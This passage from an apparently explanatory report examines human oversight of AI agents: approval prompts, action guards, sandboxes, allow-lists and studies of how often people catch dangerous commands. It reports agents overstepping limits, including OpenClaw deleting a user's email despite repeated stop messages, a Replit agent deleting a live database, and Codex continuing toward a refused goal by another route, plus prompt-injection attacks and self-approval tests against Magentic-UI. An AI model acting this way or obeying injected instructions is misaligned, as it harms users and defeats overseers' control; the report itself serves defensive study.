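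CowPilot also differs from Magentic-UI in how the user returns control to the agent. While the user is in control, the extension records their clicks and typing, and a language model removes the irrelevant ones and translates the rest into the agent's own format. When the agent resumes, it reads a single history of its own actions and the user's. A parent who had removed a child ticket would not need to tell the agent, though the agent would still have to guess why.

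Ou and colleagues tried the system on 27 web tasks with two models:

| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Person and Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, and the pair succeeded about twice as often as the agent alone, as the argument for a small amount of human involvement predicts. But three of the paper's authors played the user, and they knew the system far better than a parent would. The pair also beat a person working alone by fewer than two tasks. The 15.2% doesn't include the time spent watching. The person had to follow all the agent's steps to know which ones to stop, which could take up to 100 seconds on a twenty-step museum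 booking with a five-second window for each step. A person working with the smaller Llama model did slightly worse than a person working alone, so a weak enough agent can be a hindrance.

Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, carried out most actions unless the user intervened, but needed the user's approval for a few. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that it asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. It also had a takeover mode, in which the user could enter a password or card number directly, and a watch mode for close supervision on sensitive sites. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept all three features. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, released that October, the agent pauses on certain sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching.

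At the payment page, CowPilot would buy the museum tickets five seconds after a parent looked away, whereas Operator would wait for the parent to answer.

### Whether people who are watching notice trouble

Watch mode protects users only if they notice the problem while watching. Tang and colleagues tested this with dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate users, such as a preselected consent box or a false countdown. They built sample shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 of these designs. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on the other eight.

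The overseers watched recordings. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement, but they could not take over the browser. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice problems and veto them, but provides little evidence of how well they correct an agent after stepping in.

Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 designs, equally often on four that everyone avoided, and less often on two. Tang and colleagues report improvement on 14 because they include the ties. The biggest gain was on preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% on false claims that registration was necessary. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so one or two of them could account for the smaller differences.

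Operator itself accounts for some of the improvement. When the team ran it without a person, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Overseers had success rates of 91% to 100% on those 11. On the other five, their success rates ranged from 25% to 82%. The simple average for those five was 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone, so overseeing helped, but overseers still fell for the manipulations nearly half the time.

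Overseers also noticed less manipulation, answering that they had seen none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which people concentrate on the agent's chosen path and overlook the rest of the page. After the agent picked a product, one participant "did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

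The overseers' main defense was to give up on a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from designs they had not spotted but left the task unfinished. A parent might cancel the museum booking because the agent skipped the refund policy, and so avoid the preselected donation without ever seeing it.

People almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents and users should share responsibility for starting a handover. Agents should flag uncertainty or possible manipulation, and users should be able to take back control at any moment, much as Horvitz proposed. Several participants wanted the agent to pause whenever it had more than one reasonable option, and one suggested that it present the top three. In the museum ticket example,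 the agent would then ask the parent to choose an entry time, so the parent wouldn't have to watch for that step.

### What a working stop requires

Noticing a problem is of little use if the agent does not stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw within minutes that her agent was deleting her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat from her phone. Yue had told it to look through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction. In compaction, the software shortens the earlier part of a session to fit the limited amount of text that the model can read.

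At 6:01 p.m. Yue wrote "Do not do that," at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything," and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW." The screenshot Willison describes shows that the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. It is unclear how much email she lost. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

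According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw already recognized a plain "stop" as a command. The release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published just afterward add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, and allow punctuation after them. Yue's messages therefore probably matched none of the existing phrases, so OpenClaw treated them as ordinary chat.

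An ordinary chat message does not stop a run. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a later guide, explains that by default the model reads a new message after the current tool calls finish and before its next decision. With some other settings, the message waits until the whole run ends. It is uncertain which behavior applied to Yue. Even in the faster case, the model receives "STOP OPENCLAW" as text that it may or may not act on.

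A dependable stop has to take effect in the harness, without the model's cooperation, and it has to suit how a frightened person will act. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists 20 English phrases that abort a run, including all three of Yue's, but each must be the entire message. Typing "stop, those are my tax records" would apparently not abort the run. An always-visible stop button avoids this problem if it is on the device the person is holding. Yue had her phone, but the control that worked was on another machine.

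A stop must also end work that has already begun. One command in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old." If a loop like that runs inside a single command, it can keep deleting after the model stops choosing actions. The FAQ advises users to ask the agent to kill background processes, which again makes the stop depend on the agent.

Stopping an agent also cannot reverse a finished action. If the parent presses pause a second after the agent presses the purchase button, the museum already has the money. Yue was present, understood the danger and reacted within minutes, but the agent still acted faster than she could stop it. Her original instruction to wait for approval would have protected her better than any stop command if the harness had enforced it by holding each deletion until she agreed. Instead, the instruction was only in the conversation,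 which the software could compress.

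## Action guards: choosing which actions need approval

An action guard decides before each action runs whether a person must approve it. It can enforce the kind of instruction that Summer Yue gave her agent. Most commercial agents have something similar. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working.

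The difficulty with action guards is choosing which actions to hold for approval, because asking the user to approve all twenty steps of a museum booking would use up the time the agent saves.

### The two-stage guard in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI's developers label in advance every action its agents can take as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling a page never is, and clicking a button may be. The first stage of the guard sends "always" actions to the user, who can approve or reject them, and lets "never" actions run. "Maybe" actions go to a second stage, where a language model judges whether they need approval.

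The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the session. In paraphrase, its instructions pose four questions:

- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data, or the state of an important system?
- Could it affect other people or outside organizations in a significant way?

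If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the action needs approval. The instructions include examples, such as making a purchase (ask) and typing an ordinary search query (don't ask), and a direction to "err on the side of caution" when the judge is unsure. The judge replies with only "YES" or "NO".

Five actions from the museum booking would probably pass through the guard like this:

| Proposed action | Label | Judge's likely answer | Outcome |
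|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll down the ticket calendar | Never | Not consulted | Runs |
| Click on Saturday the 12th | Maybe | No approval needed | Runs |
| Click "Add to cart" | Maybe | Approval needed | Parent decides |
| Click "Buy now" | Maybe | Approval needed | Parent decides |
| Upload proof of address for a local discount | Always | Not consulted | Parent decides |

The third row shows a drawback of caution. In the user study by Mozannar and colleagues, the guard asked for approval to add items to a cart, which is easy to undo, and six participants called that prompt unnecessary. Participants did want prompts for payments, emails and subscriptions. Two others preferred more prompts than were strictly needed, so that they wouldn't miss an important decision. No single threshold would have suited everyone, but Magentic-UI lets users require approval for every action. Mozannar and colleagues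 suggest that a future system could learn to ask less often as a user comes to trust it.

The second row shows a limit of the approach. If the agent clicks on the 19th by mistake, the guard will correctly allow the click, because selecting a date does no harm. The mistake costs money only when the agent clicks "Buy now". The parent can catch it there only if the prompt or the page shows the date.

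### Why the same click can be harmless or final

A tool call for a click may contain little more than the position of a button, so the same call can open a calendar on one page and charge a card on another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click carries little meaning in itself but is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Shell commands usually have more direct power over files and programs, but they are often easier to inspect because their text describes what they will do.

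The wording on a button can help the judge decide whether a click needs approval, but not always. "Continue" might open a summary page on one museum's website and place the order on another's. The judge has to work out what the button does from the session history, and it may misread the page just as the agent did. A malicious page could also try to mislead both. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, since an attack that works on the agent's model may also work on the model that guards it.

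The first stage is useful because no web page can change a fixed label. But labels are crude, and an action wrongly labeled "never" always runs without approval. If a developer gave that label to opening links, for example, the agent could open a link that confirms a subscription as soon as the browser loads it, without asking the user.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weighing five things before interrupting a person: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user meant, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this context. Magentic-UI's four questions cover the first two but leave out confidence and novelty. The guide also recommends approval for every irreversible action. This rule is easy to apply, but it requires the same approval for a two-dollar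 purchase as for a two-thousand-dollar one.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A simple rule can account for the size of the loss. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *c* the chance that the person catches it when asked, and *k* the loss from interrupting the person.

If the agent doesn't ask, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it does ask, a harmful action gets through only when the person misses it, so the average loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*), but the person also pays *k*. Asking is therefore better when:

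*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

This is a version of the deferral rule for cases in which the person can only approve or refuse. It assumes that the person never refuses a harmless action and that catching a harmful one prevents the whole loss. The numbers below are invented, and losses are in minutes of the parent's time:

| | Add tickets to cart | Pay for tickets | Pay, but the parent barely looks |
|---|---|---|---|
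| Chance of harm (*p*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss (*L*) | 2 | 120 | 120 |
| Chance of catching it (*c*) | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Average loss prevented | 0.08 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Cost of asking (*k*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask? | No | Yes | No |

In the last column, the payment is as dangerous as before, but the prompt now wastes more time than it saves. Without it, the average loss is 6 minutes. With it, the total is 6.2 minutes, because the parent spends half a minute on the prompt and still misses 95% of the mistakes. In this example, the prompt is worthwhile only if the parent catches more than about 8% of harmful payments. Below that, the designer needs some other protection, such as making the mistake less likely, making it quicker to fix, or not letting the agent pay at all.

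Researchers can measure the catch rate, which probably depends on how many prompts the person has already answered. Suppose that prompts for the other nineteen steps of the booking cut the parent's chance of catching a bad payment from 80% to 40%. The payment prompt then prevents 2.4 minutes of loss instead of 4.8, so the needless prompts take up the parent's time and also make the payment prompt less effective.

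The loss is also hard to estimate, because it includes whatever follows from the action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. If the agent buys tickets for the wrong Saturday and then books trains to match, the train fares are part of the loss from the first purchase.

An attacker can also make *p* almost impossible to estimate by building a payment page that looks ordinary, so it seems sensible to set some limits that don't depend on the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller version of the rule, in which an agent chooses between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. The rule weighs the benefits against the burden of interruptions and questions, the loss of privacy and the effort of rolling back mistakes. But if it is unknown whether the user has authorized an action with outside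 effects, the agent may ask about it but may not take it, whatever the expected benefit.

### Confirm, supervise or decline

OpenAI took a tiered approach with Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. That led to three levels of safeguard:

- **Confirm.** Besides orders and emails, this level covers actions such as deleting a calendar event.
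- **Supervise.** Watch mode applies on some sites, such as email services, and pauses Operator if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
- **Decline.** Operator refuses some tasks outright, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks.

Magentic-UI's labels have no equivalent of the third level. Even a good prompt leaves some risk, which may be too high when the possible loss is large. Suppose a bank transfer has a 1% chance of going to the wrong account, which would lose $20,000 (these numbers are also invented). A prompt that catches 80% of such errors prevents an average loss of $160 per transfer but leaves $40. Refusing the task removes that too, but the user then has to make the transfer.

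OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks without safeguards to see how often it made mistakes. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

After OpenAI added the safeguards, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, on a test of 607 tasks. A later version scored 94%, with 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 91% for Operator's successor, though the company considers this an underestimate. The rate was between 99.9% and 100% for three critical kinds of action, namely payments, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions.

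These results are good, but they measure only whether the agent asks when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI also estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This is so close to the 92% result that OpenAI seems to have assumed users catch nearly every mistake when Operator asks.

Operator has no separate judge, because OpenAI trained the model itself to ask for approval. Microsoft has moved in the same direction with its successor to Magentic-UI, described in Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026), where a model called Fara1.5 controls the browser and stops at "critical points". In *Fara1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues define three kinds of critical point: the task needs personal information that the user hasn't given, the request is too vague for the current step, or the agent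 is about to do something irreversible without prior approval. They generated example runs with a stronger model and a simulated user, and discarded any run in which the agent handled a critical point badly.

This lets developers correct a guard that asks for approval too often. After seeing how people used the previous model, Microsoft Research adjusted the critical points to stop them from blocking useful work such as filling in forms. However, a prompt injection that takes over the model may also take over the decision to ask. MagenticLite does keep a separate check in the harness for critical actions in code.

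### Letting the person change the action

Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides approving or rejecting an action. A parent who sees the wrong entry time on an otherwise correct order would rather change the time than reject the order and explain why.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets developers choose which actions need approval in its Bedrock Agents service. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an assistant that books time off for employees. It can look up an employee's remaining days without approval, but needs approval to book, change or cancel leave.

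With *user confirmation*, the employee sees the proposed request and presses "Confirm" or "Reject". If they confirm, the agent carries it out. With *return of control*, the agent only prepares the request. The company's application displays it as a form, the employee edits it if necessary, and the application submits the final version. For example, an employee who notices that their leave would start on a Sunday can change the date.

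Return of control takes more work to build, and the application can't rely on the agent's earlier checks. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave left asks for three. The agent accepts the request, but the employee then changes the number on the form to 100, which the application has to catch.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, includes a similar feature. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, developers list the tools that need review and choose which responses to allow for each. A person may approve a call, edit it or reject it with feedback. If the call is a question for the user, they can answer it. Developers can also add a condition, for example to hold only purchases over $50 for review. The software saves the agent's state while it waits, so the person could respond hours later.

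When the agent resumes after that delay, LangChain checks the condition again, and if it no longer applies, the action runs even if the person rejected it. Suppose a developer requires approval only for purchases made after 10 p.m. The agent tries to buy the tickets at 11 p.m., and the parent rejects the purchase at breakfast. The condition is false by then, so the purchase goes through. LangChain tells developers to use conditions that always give the same result for the same call. It also warns that if a person answers several prompts together and one answer is invalid, some of the approved actions may run but still appear to be pending. Answering those prompts again would run the actions twice.

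### Undo, drafts and dry runs

An undo option can reduce the expected loss enough to replace approval, provided that someone notices the mistake in time. If the museum gives full refunds until the day before the visit, a wrong purchase might waste 5 minutes of the parent's time instead of 120. With the other numbers unchanged, a prompt would then prevent an average loss of 0.2 minutes but take 0.5 minutes, so the agent might as well buy the tickets and tell the parent afterward.

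Software can often make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Two of Operator's five more serious mistakes were bulk removals of email labels. These are hard to undo mainly because nobody recorded which emails had which labels. A harness that saved a list first could restore the labels, as long as the agent couldn't delete the list. Undo doesn't help when someone else has already read the information, as with the email to the wrong person.

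For messages, a draft works better. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator writes an email asking for a password reset and then asks whether to send it. Everything before sending is reversible, so it needs no approval prompts, and the user can judge the actual message instead of a description. A full shopping cart is also a kind of draft. The agent can choose the date, entry time and tickets, and the parent reviews them once, before paying.

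In a dry run, the software reports what an action would change without changing anything. In Yue's case, the agent could have listed the emails it intended to delete, and the harness could then have allowed it to delete only those. But the results of a dry run can go out of date. If the deletion is delayed, a command to delete everything older than a week may no longer match the list the user checked.

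### Allow-lists and sandboxes

Users of Magentic-UI can set an allow-list of websites that its browser agent may visit without approval. For any other site, the system asks the user for approval and shows the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit. A parent who lists only the museum's website would receive a prompt before the agent opened a reseller's. The software can check an address against the list without a language model, so persuasive text on a page does not affect the result.

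The list only limits where the agent can act, though, so the agent can still do something wrong on an allowed site, such as buying a membership on the museum's website. Lists also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues warn that each "always allow" click expands an agent's permissions, and that the products they examined have no principled way to reduce them.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in isolated containers, and the browser is separate from the user's own, so it has no saved passwords or logged-in accounts. At launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's command line download only images and certain datasets. A badly configured sandbox offers much less protection. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that let the agent change live systems during development work.

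### The test of 24 attacks

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI's safeguards together in 24 scenarios they designed. Four were direct requests to do something risky, such as reading a private key. Seven involved deceptive web pages and pop-ups, and twelve involved malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages. The last was an instruction for the agent to open its own control interface and approve its own plans.

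None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. In a development version with the safeguards deliberately disabled, prompt injections did lead the agent to take seriously harmful actions. The defenses that worked in the default version were quite varied:

| What happened | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote a new plan and waited for approval | 15 |
| The agent ignored or avoided the attack | 4 |
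| The agent asked permission, and the sandbox would have blocked the action anyway | 3 |
| The agent went ahead, but the sandbox contained nothing sensitive | 1 |
| The software blocked the agent from its own interface | 1 |

In the scenario where the agent went ahead, someone asked it to print the system's environment variables, which are settings that often include secret keys. It did so, apparently without asking, although the judge's instructions list code that leaks system information as an example of an action that needs approval. The guard therefore seems to have missed this action, but no harm resulted because the sandbox held no keys. In the three scenarios where the agent asked permission, the sandbox would also have protected a user who approved by mistake.

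The sandbox limits the damage when the guard or the person fails, and the guard checks actions that the sandbox has to allow. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also recommends sandboxes to contain agents' mistakes. Its companion report lists least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and human oversight as separate principles.

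A sandbox cannot protect resources the agent needs for its task. The parent's agent needs a payment card to buy tickets, so isolating it won't stop it from buying the wrong ones. MagenticLite's browsers can also keep cookies and logged-in sessions between tasks. This is convenient, but it gives a hijacked agent access to more of the user's accounts, so the guard has to block more kinds of harmful action.

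Twenty-four scenarios is also a small test. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks in 24 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. Real attackers can also study the safeguards and adapt.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

The scenario about the control interface shows a weakness specific to agents that use a browser. Magentic-UI's approval button is on a web page, so if its agent could open that page, it could click the button and approve its own actions. Magentic-UI prevents this by blocking the page's address.

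It is safer still if the agent cannot carry out the action itself. In one design that AWS describes, a separate approval application holds the credentials needed to let the work continue, and the reviewer uses only that application. Return of control offers similar protection if the agent has no other way to submit the request, because then only the application can complete it.

The wording of the approval prompt also matters. If the agent writes it, a mistaken agent will describe its mistake as correct, and a hijacked one may lie. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a separate program builds the confirmation message from the proposed action and the current state of the system. Each confirmation allows one action to be taken once, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. This also helps when conditions change while the person is deciding. If the parent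 approves a payment of $84 and the price then rises to $110, the old approval no longer counts. Answering a question doesn't count as approval either, so a customer who explains why they want to cancel a booking has not yet agreed to cancel it.

A gate in the harness can prevent damage even after the agent's judgment has failed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of an error. Many gave in and "corrected" work that had been right. The researchers then had the harness hold any destructive action until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to find evidence first reduced it by about 69%. But the experiment involved mistaken users, and an instruction is likely to be less dependable against an attacker who can tell the agent to ignore it.

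Even a guard that the agent can't tamper with may miss a problem if it checks one action at a time. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note then redirect the agent. The final step passes every check, but the workflow as a whole sends out information that the user said not to send. The paper proposes that approval prompts show the combined consequences of the pending and earlier actions, compared with what the user originally allowed. It also cautions that such a summary brings its own risks, presumably because a person may trust it when it is wrong.

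The museum booking follows the same pattern. The agent picks the wrong Saturday in a click that needs no approval, and several steps later it asks to press "Buy now". The parent would have nothing to object to if the prompt showed only the button, but if it said "two adult and two child tickets, Saturday the 19th, 2 p.m., $84, non-refundable", a parent who read it could notice both the wrong date and the clash with nap time.

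## How well people catch dangerous actions in approval prompts

An approval prompt that gives the date, the price and the refund terms helps a parent only if they read it and notice what is wrong. The argument for limited human involvement assumes that people can catch the errors that matter. Anthropic tested this assumption in 2026 by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones.

### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

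Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt.

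Only 143 testers refused, which is 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated approver (a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person), and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlap like this:

| | Automated approver blocked | Automated approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
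| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection beyond the automated approver. They refused six of the 116 commands that got past it, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the automated approver's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention from answering many prompts, most of them harmless, is called approval fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, though, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. The decline may also be partly an artifact. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the planted prompt's position, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

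In the earlier museum payment example, a prompt was worth the interruption only if the parent caught more than about 8% of harmful payments. The prompt would be worth it at the testers' early catch rate but not at their late one.

Real users might well do better, because the testers had no stake in the code and some may have assumed, correctly, that the study would not let them destroy anything. Anthropic tested one kind of prompt, with one planted command per person, so the 13.6% is a share of people, not any one person's success rate. Some developers may catch nearly everything. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

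Anthropic also used the result to justify making its own product the default. Its account of the experiment omits how many harmless commands the testers and the automated approver refused, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100% for catching dangerous ones. Even so, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated approver.

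### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in an August article that they approved 97%. Neither figure measures how carefully users read the prompts.

Suppose that two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, five of which are dangerous, and each refuses 30 (the numbers are invented):

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
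|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Careless developer | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |

The approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch dangerous requests. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, catching all of them rather than none lowers the rate by at most half a percentage point, and reviewers might also refuse harmless requests because they would rather do the job another way. The rise in the rate from 93% to 97% could mean either that people are paying less attention or that newer models make fewer requests that people don't want.

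Users' settings are harder to explain away. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt. It says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data. It is not quite clear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of users with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

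In addition, 62% of users had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. Some of these people were probably working in a sandbox, where running without prompts can be reasonable. For the rest, how well they review prompts hardly matters, because they are never asked to approve the commands most able to do damage.

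### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

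At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users had chosen their own mode, so this result may not confirm the experiment. Manual approval was still the default, and developers working on live systems had a reason to keep it, since Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Sessions with manual approval might therefore contain more serious harm because the work was more dangerous, even if the people reviewing it were no worse than the automated approver. The bias could also run the other way, since auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do damage.

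Anthropic's comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which could make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found. That might happen if, for example, the systems flagged dangerous attempts even when the automated approver had blocked them. Anthropic doesn't give the counts needed to check this, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

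### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

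Most respondents (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for anything unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and much like what an action guard does, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

Catch rates don't measure what an agent does after a refusal. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. A refusal blocks one action, but an agent with the same goal may look for another way to reach it. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

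They also caution against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have clicked out of tiredness or haste. This is a problem for guards that would learn to ask less often as a user comes to trust them. For example, if a parent approves ten purchases without reading them, those approvals are not a good reason to skip the prompt for the eleventh.

Developers who carefully review the code agents write do not seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code and 67% among the others, a difference too small to mean much. Reviewing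 code is no substitute for reviewing actions, because an agent can read a password file and send it somewhere without leaving a trace in the code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow such news are also more candid about their habits. Still, these results give little reason to think that warning developers about the risks would fix the problem.

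Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports, so they cannot show how many dangerous requests people miss. But many developers describe the same behavior in their own work, which makes Anthropic's result harder to dismiss as a product of an artificial test.

### Why people miss dangerous requests

**Habituation.** People pay less attention to something the more often they see it, especially if nothing bad has followed. Salerno and colleagues note that researchers found this with computer security warnings long before LLM agents existed. In a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people similarly tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought when they looked like familiar boilerplate. With Claude Code, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across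 products*. Some of the 1,053 testers may have brought the habit with them, which would help explain why most missed the command even early in a session.

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, even when they are rested and willing. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

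scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, making about 409,000 decisions. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. They missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. By contrast, testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

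Two smaller experiments in which bad requests were common also had much higher catch rates than Anthropic's:

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (approval of every action) | 39% | 59.6% |
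| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (conventional prompt) | 50% | 45.0% |

The rarity of threats is probably not the only reason for the difference, because the requests were also of different kinds, and judging them was the participants' main job in the last three experiments. But the comparison suggests that a test with many threats will overstate how well people catch them when threats are rare.

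It may also make them too suspicious. In the game, players refused a harmless command that cleared out old build files 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A developer who was this suspicious all day would soon look for a setting to turn the prompts off.

**Unreadable commands.** Many products show the user a command without explaining its effect. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part. One of its examples is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

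The threat players missed most often, "npm run analyze", had the same form. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. The approval rate for three commands that hid their effect behind a familiar script name was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of a similar kind.

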